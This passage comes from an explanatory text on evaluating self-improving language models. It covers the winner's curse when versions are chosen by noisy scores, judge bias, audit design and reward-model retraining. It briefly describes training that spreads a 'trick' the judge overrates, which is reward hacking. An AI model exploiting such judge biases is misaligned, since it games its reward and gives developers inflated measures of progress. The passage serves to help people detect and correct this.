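A reported gain can be too large even when the evaluator has no bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current one. The questions had known answers and fixed scoring rules, so no judge could bias the scores.

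But a version can come first because it happens to suit those questions. Suppose all four versions are exactly as good as the current one, and each measured difference has independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 points. The highest-scoring version will look about 8 points better than the current one on average. This is the winner's curse, and reusing the same questions in every round lets the error build up.

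In their main experiment, Hu and Tang compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 separate questions, in four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. The final score was too high by an average of 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In one combination, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6, a drop small enough to be noise. Two established prompt-optimisation tools had the same problem. On a classification task, the measured gain with GEPA, one of these tools, was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2.

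Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on questions that were not used for selection. With 64 such questions, the reported gain was right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as many real gains.

Fresh questions remove selection noise but not evaluator bias, so a developer who uses a judge to choose between versions has to check for both. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example is the best of many versions, and its score on the questions used to choose it is 0.90:

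| Measurement | Result | What the drop from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on the selection questions | 0.90 | – |
| Judge's score on fresh questions | 0.85 | Selection noise, 0.05 |
| Experts' grade on the fresh questions | 0.65 | The judge's offset, 0.20 |

If the starting score of 0.72 came from a large set of questions, the reported gain of 0.18 is made up of a true gain of 0.02, a change in offset of 0.11 and selection noise of 0.05. More selection questions would shrink only the selection noise. In best-of-n sampling, the score stays inflated even on fresh questions, because the system selects by score again on each one.

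### What this requires of audits

Audits have to sample the current system's outputs. Suppose the judge overrates a trick that appears in 0.1% of a chatbot's answers before training. A random audit of 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. If training makes the trick appear in 30% of answers, the old audit will probably contain no sign of what is now a large bias, while a new audit of 100 answers will include about 30 examples. Rescoring a fixed anchor set won't reveal the change either, because neither its answers nor the judge has changed.

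The developer also has to repeat the audits as training proceeds. The Kalman filter described earlier can carry the estimate from one audit to the next, but it assumes that the offset is as likely to fall as to rise, and optimisation mostly pushes it up. If the offset rises by 0.01 between audits and the filter's gain is 0.14, the estimate will eventually be about 0.07 too low (0.01/0.14) just before each audit. The developer can add an upward trend to the filter or use only the latest batch.

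Finally, the audits used to measure the result must not also be used to produce it. Suppose the developer saves ten versions during training, audits 100 answers from each, and releases the one with the best audited quality. If all ten are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the released version will look about 0.05 better than it is, on average. Auditing a new sample of its answers removes this bias. A new sample is also needed if the developer has used the audit labels to correct the reward, since the model has already learned from them.

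### Does correcting the reward solve the problem?

It depends on the correction. Penalising a single known bias can simply move the problem, as the length experiment showed. Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh human labels as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by

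β × d × log k

Every doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from 8 rounds to 16 helps no more than going from 1 to 2. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, likewise describes retraining as slowing overoptimisation with diminishing returns. The formula is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't recover the part of the gain lost to selecting ordinary noise.

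Each new reward model also has its own offset, so the developer should use the same reward model to score saved outputs from the old and new systems, and audit both sets again.

Building random audits into training comes closest to a solution, because on average it replaces the judge's reward with the auditors' grades. But training will then favour whatever the auditors overrate, including anything the judge also overrates. This is still an improvement if the auditors are more accurate than the judge, which is easier to ensure for code than for essays.
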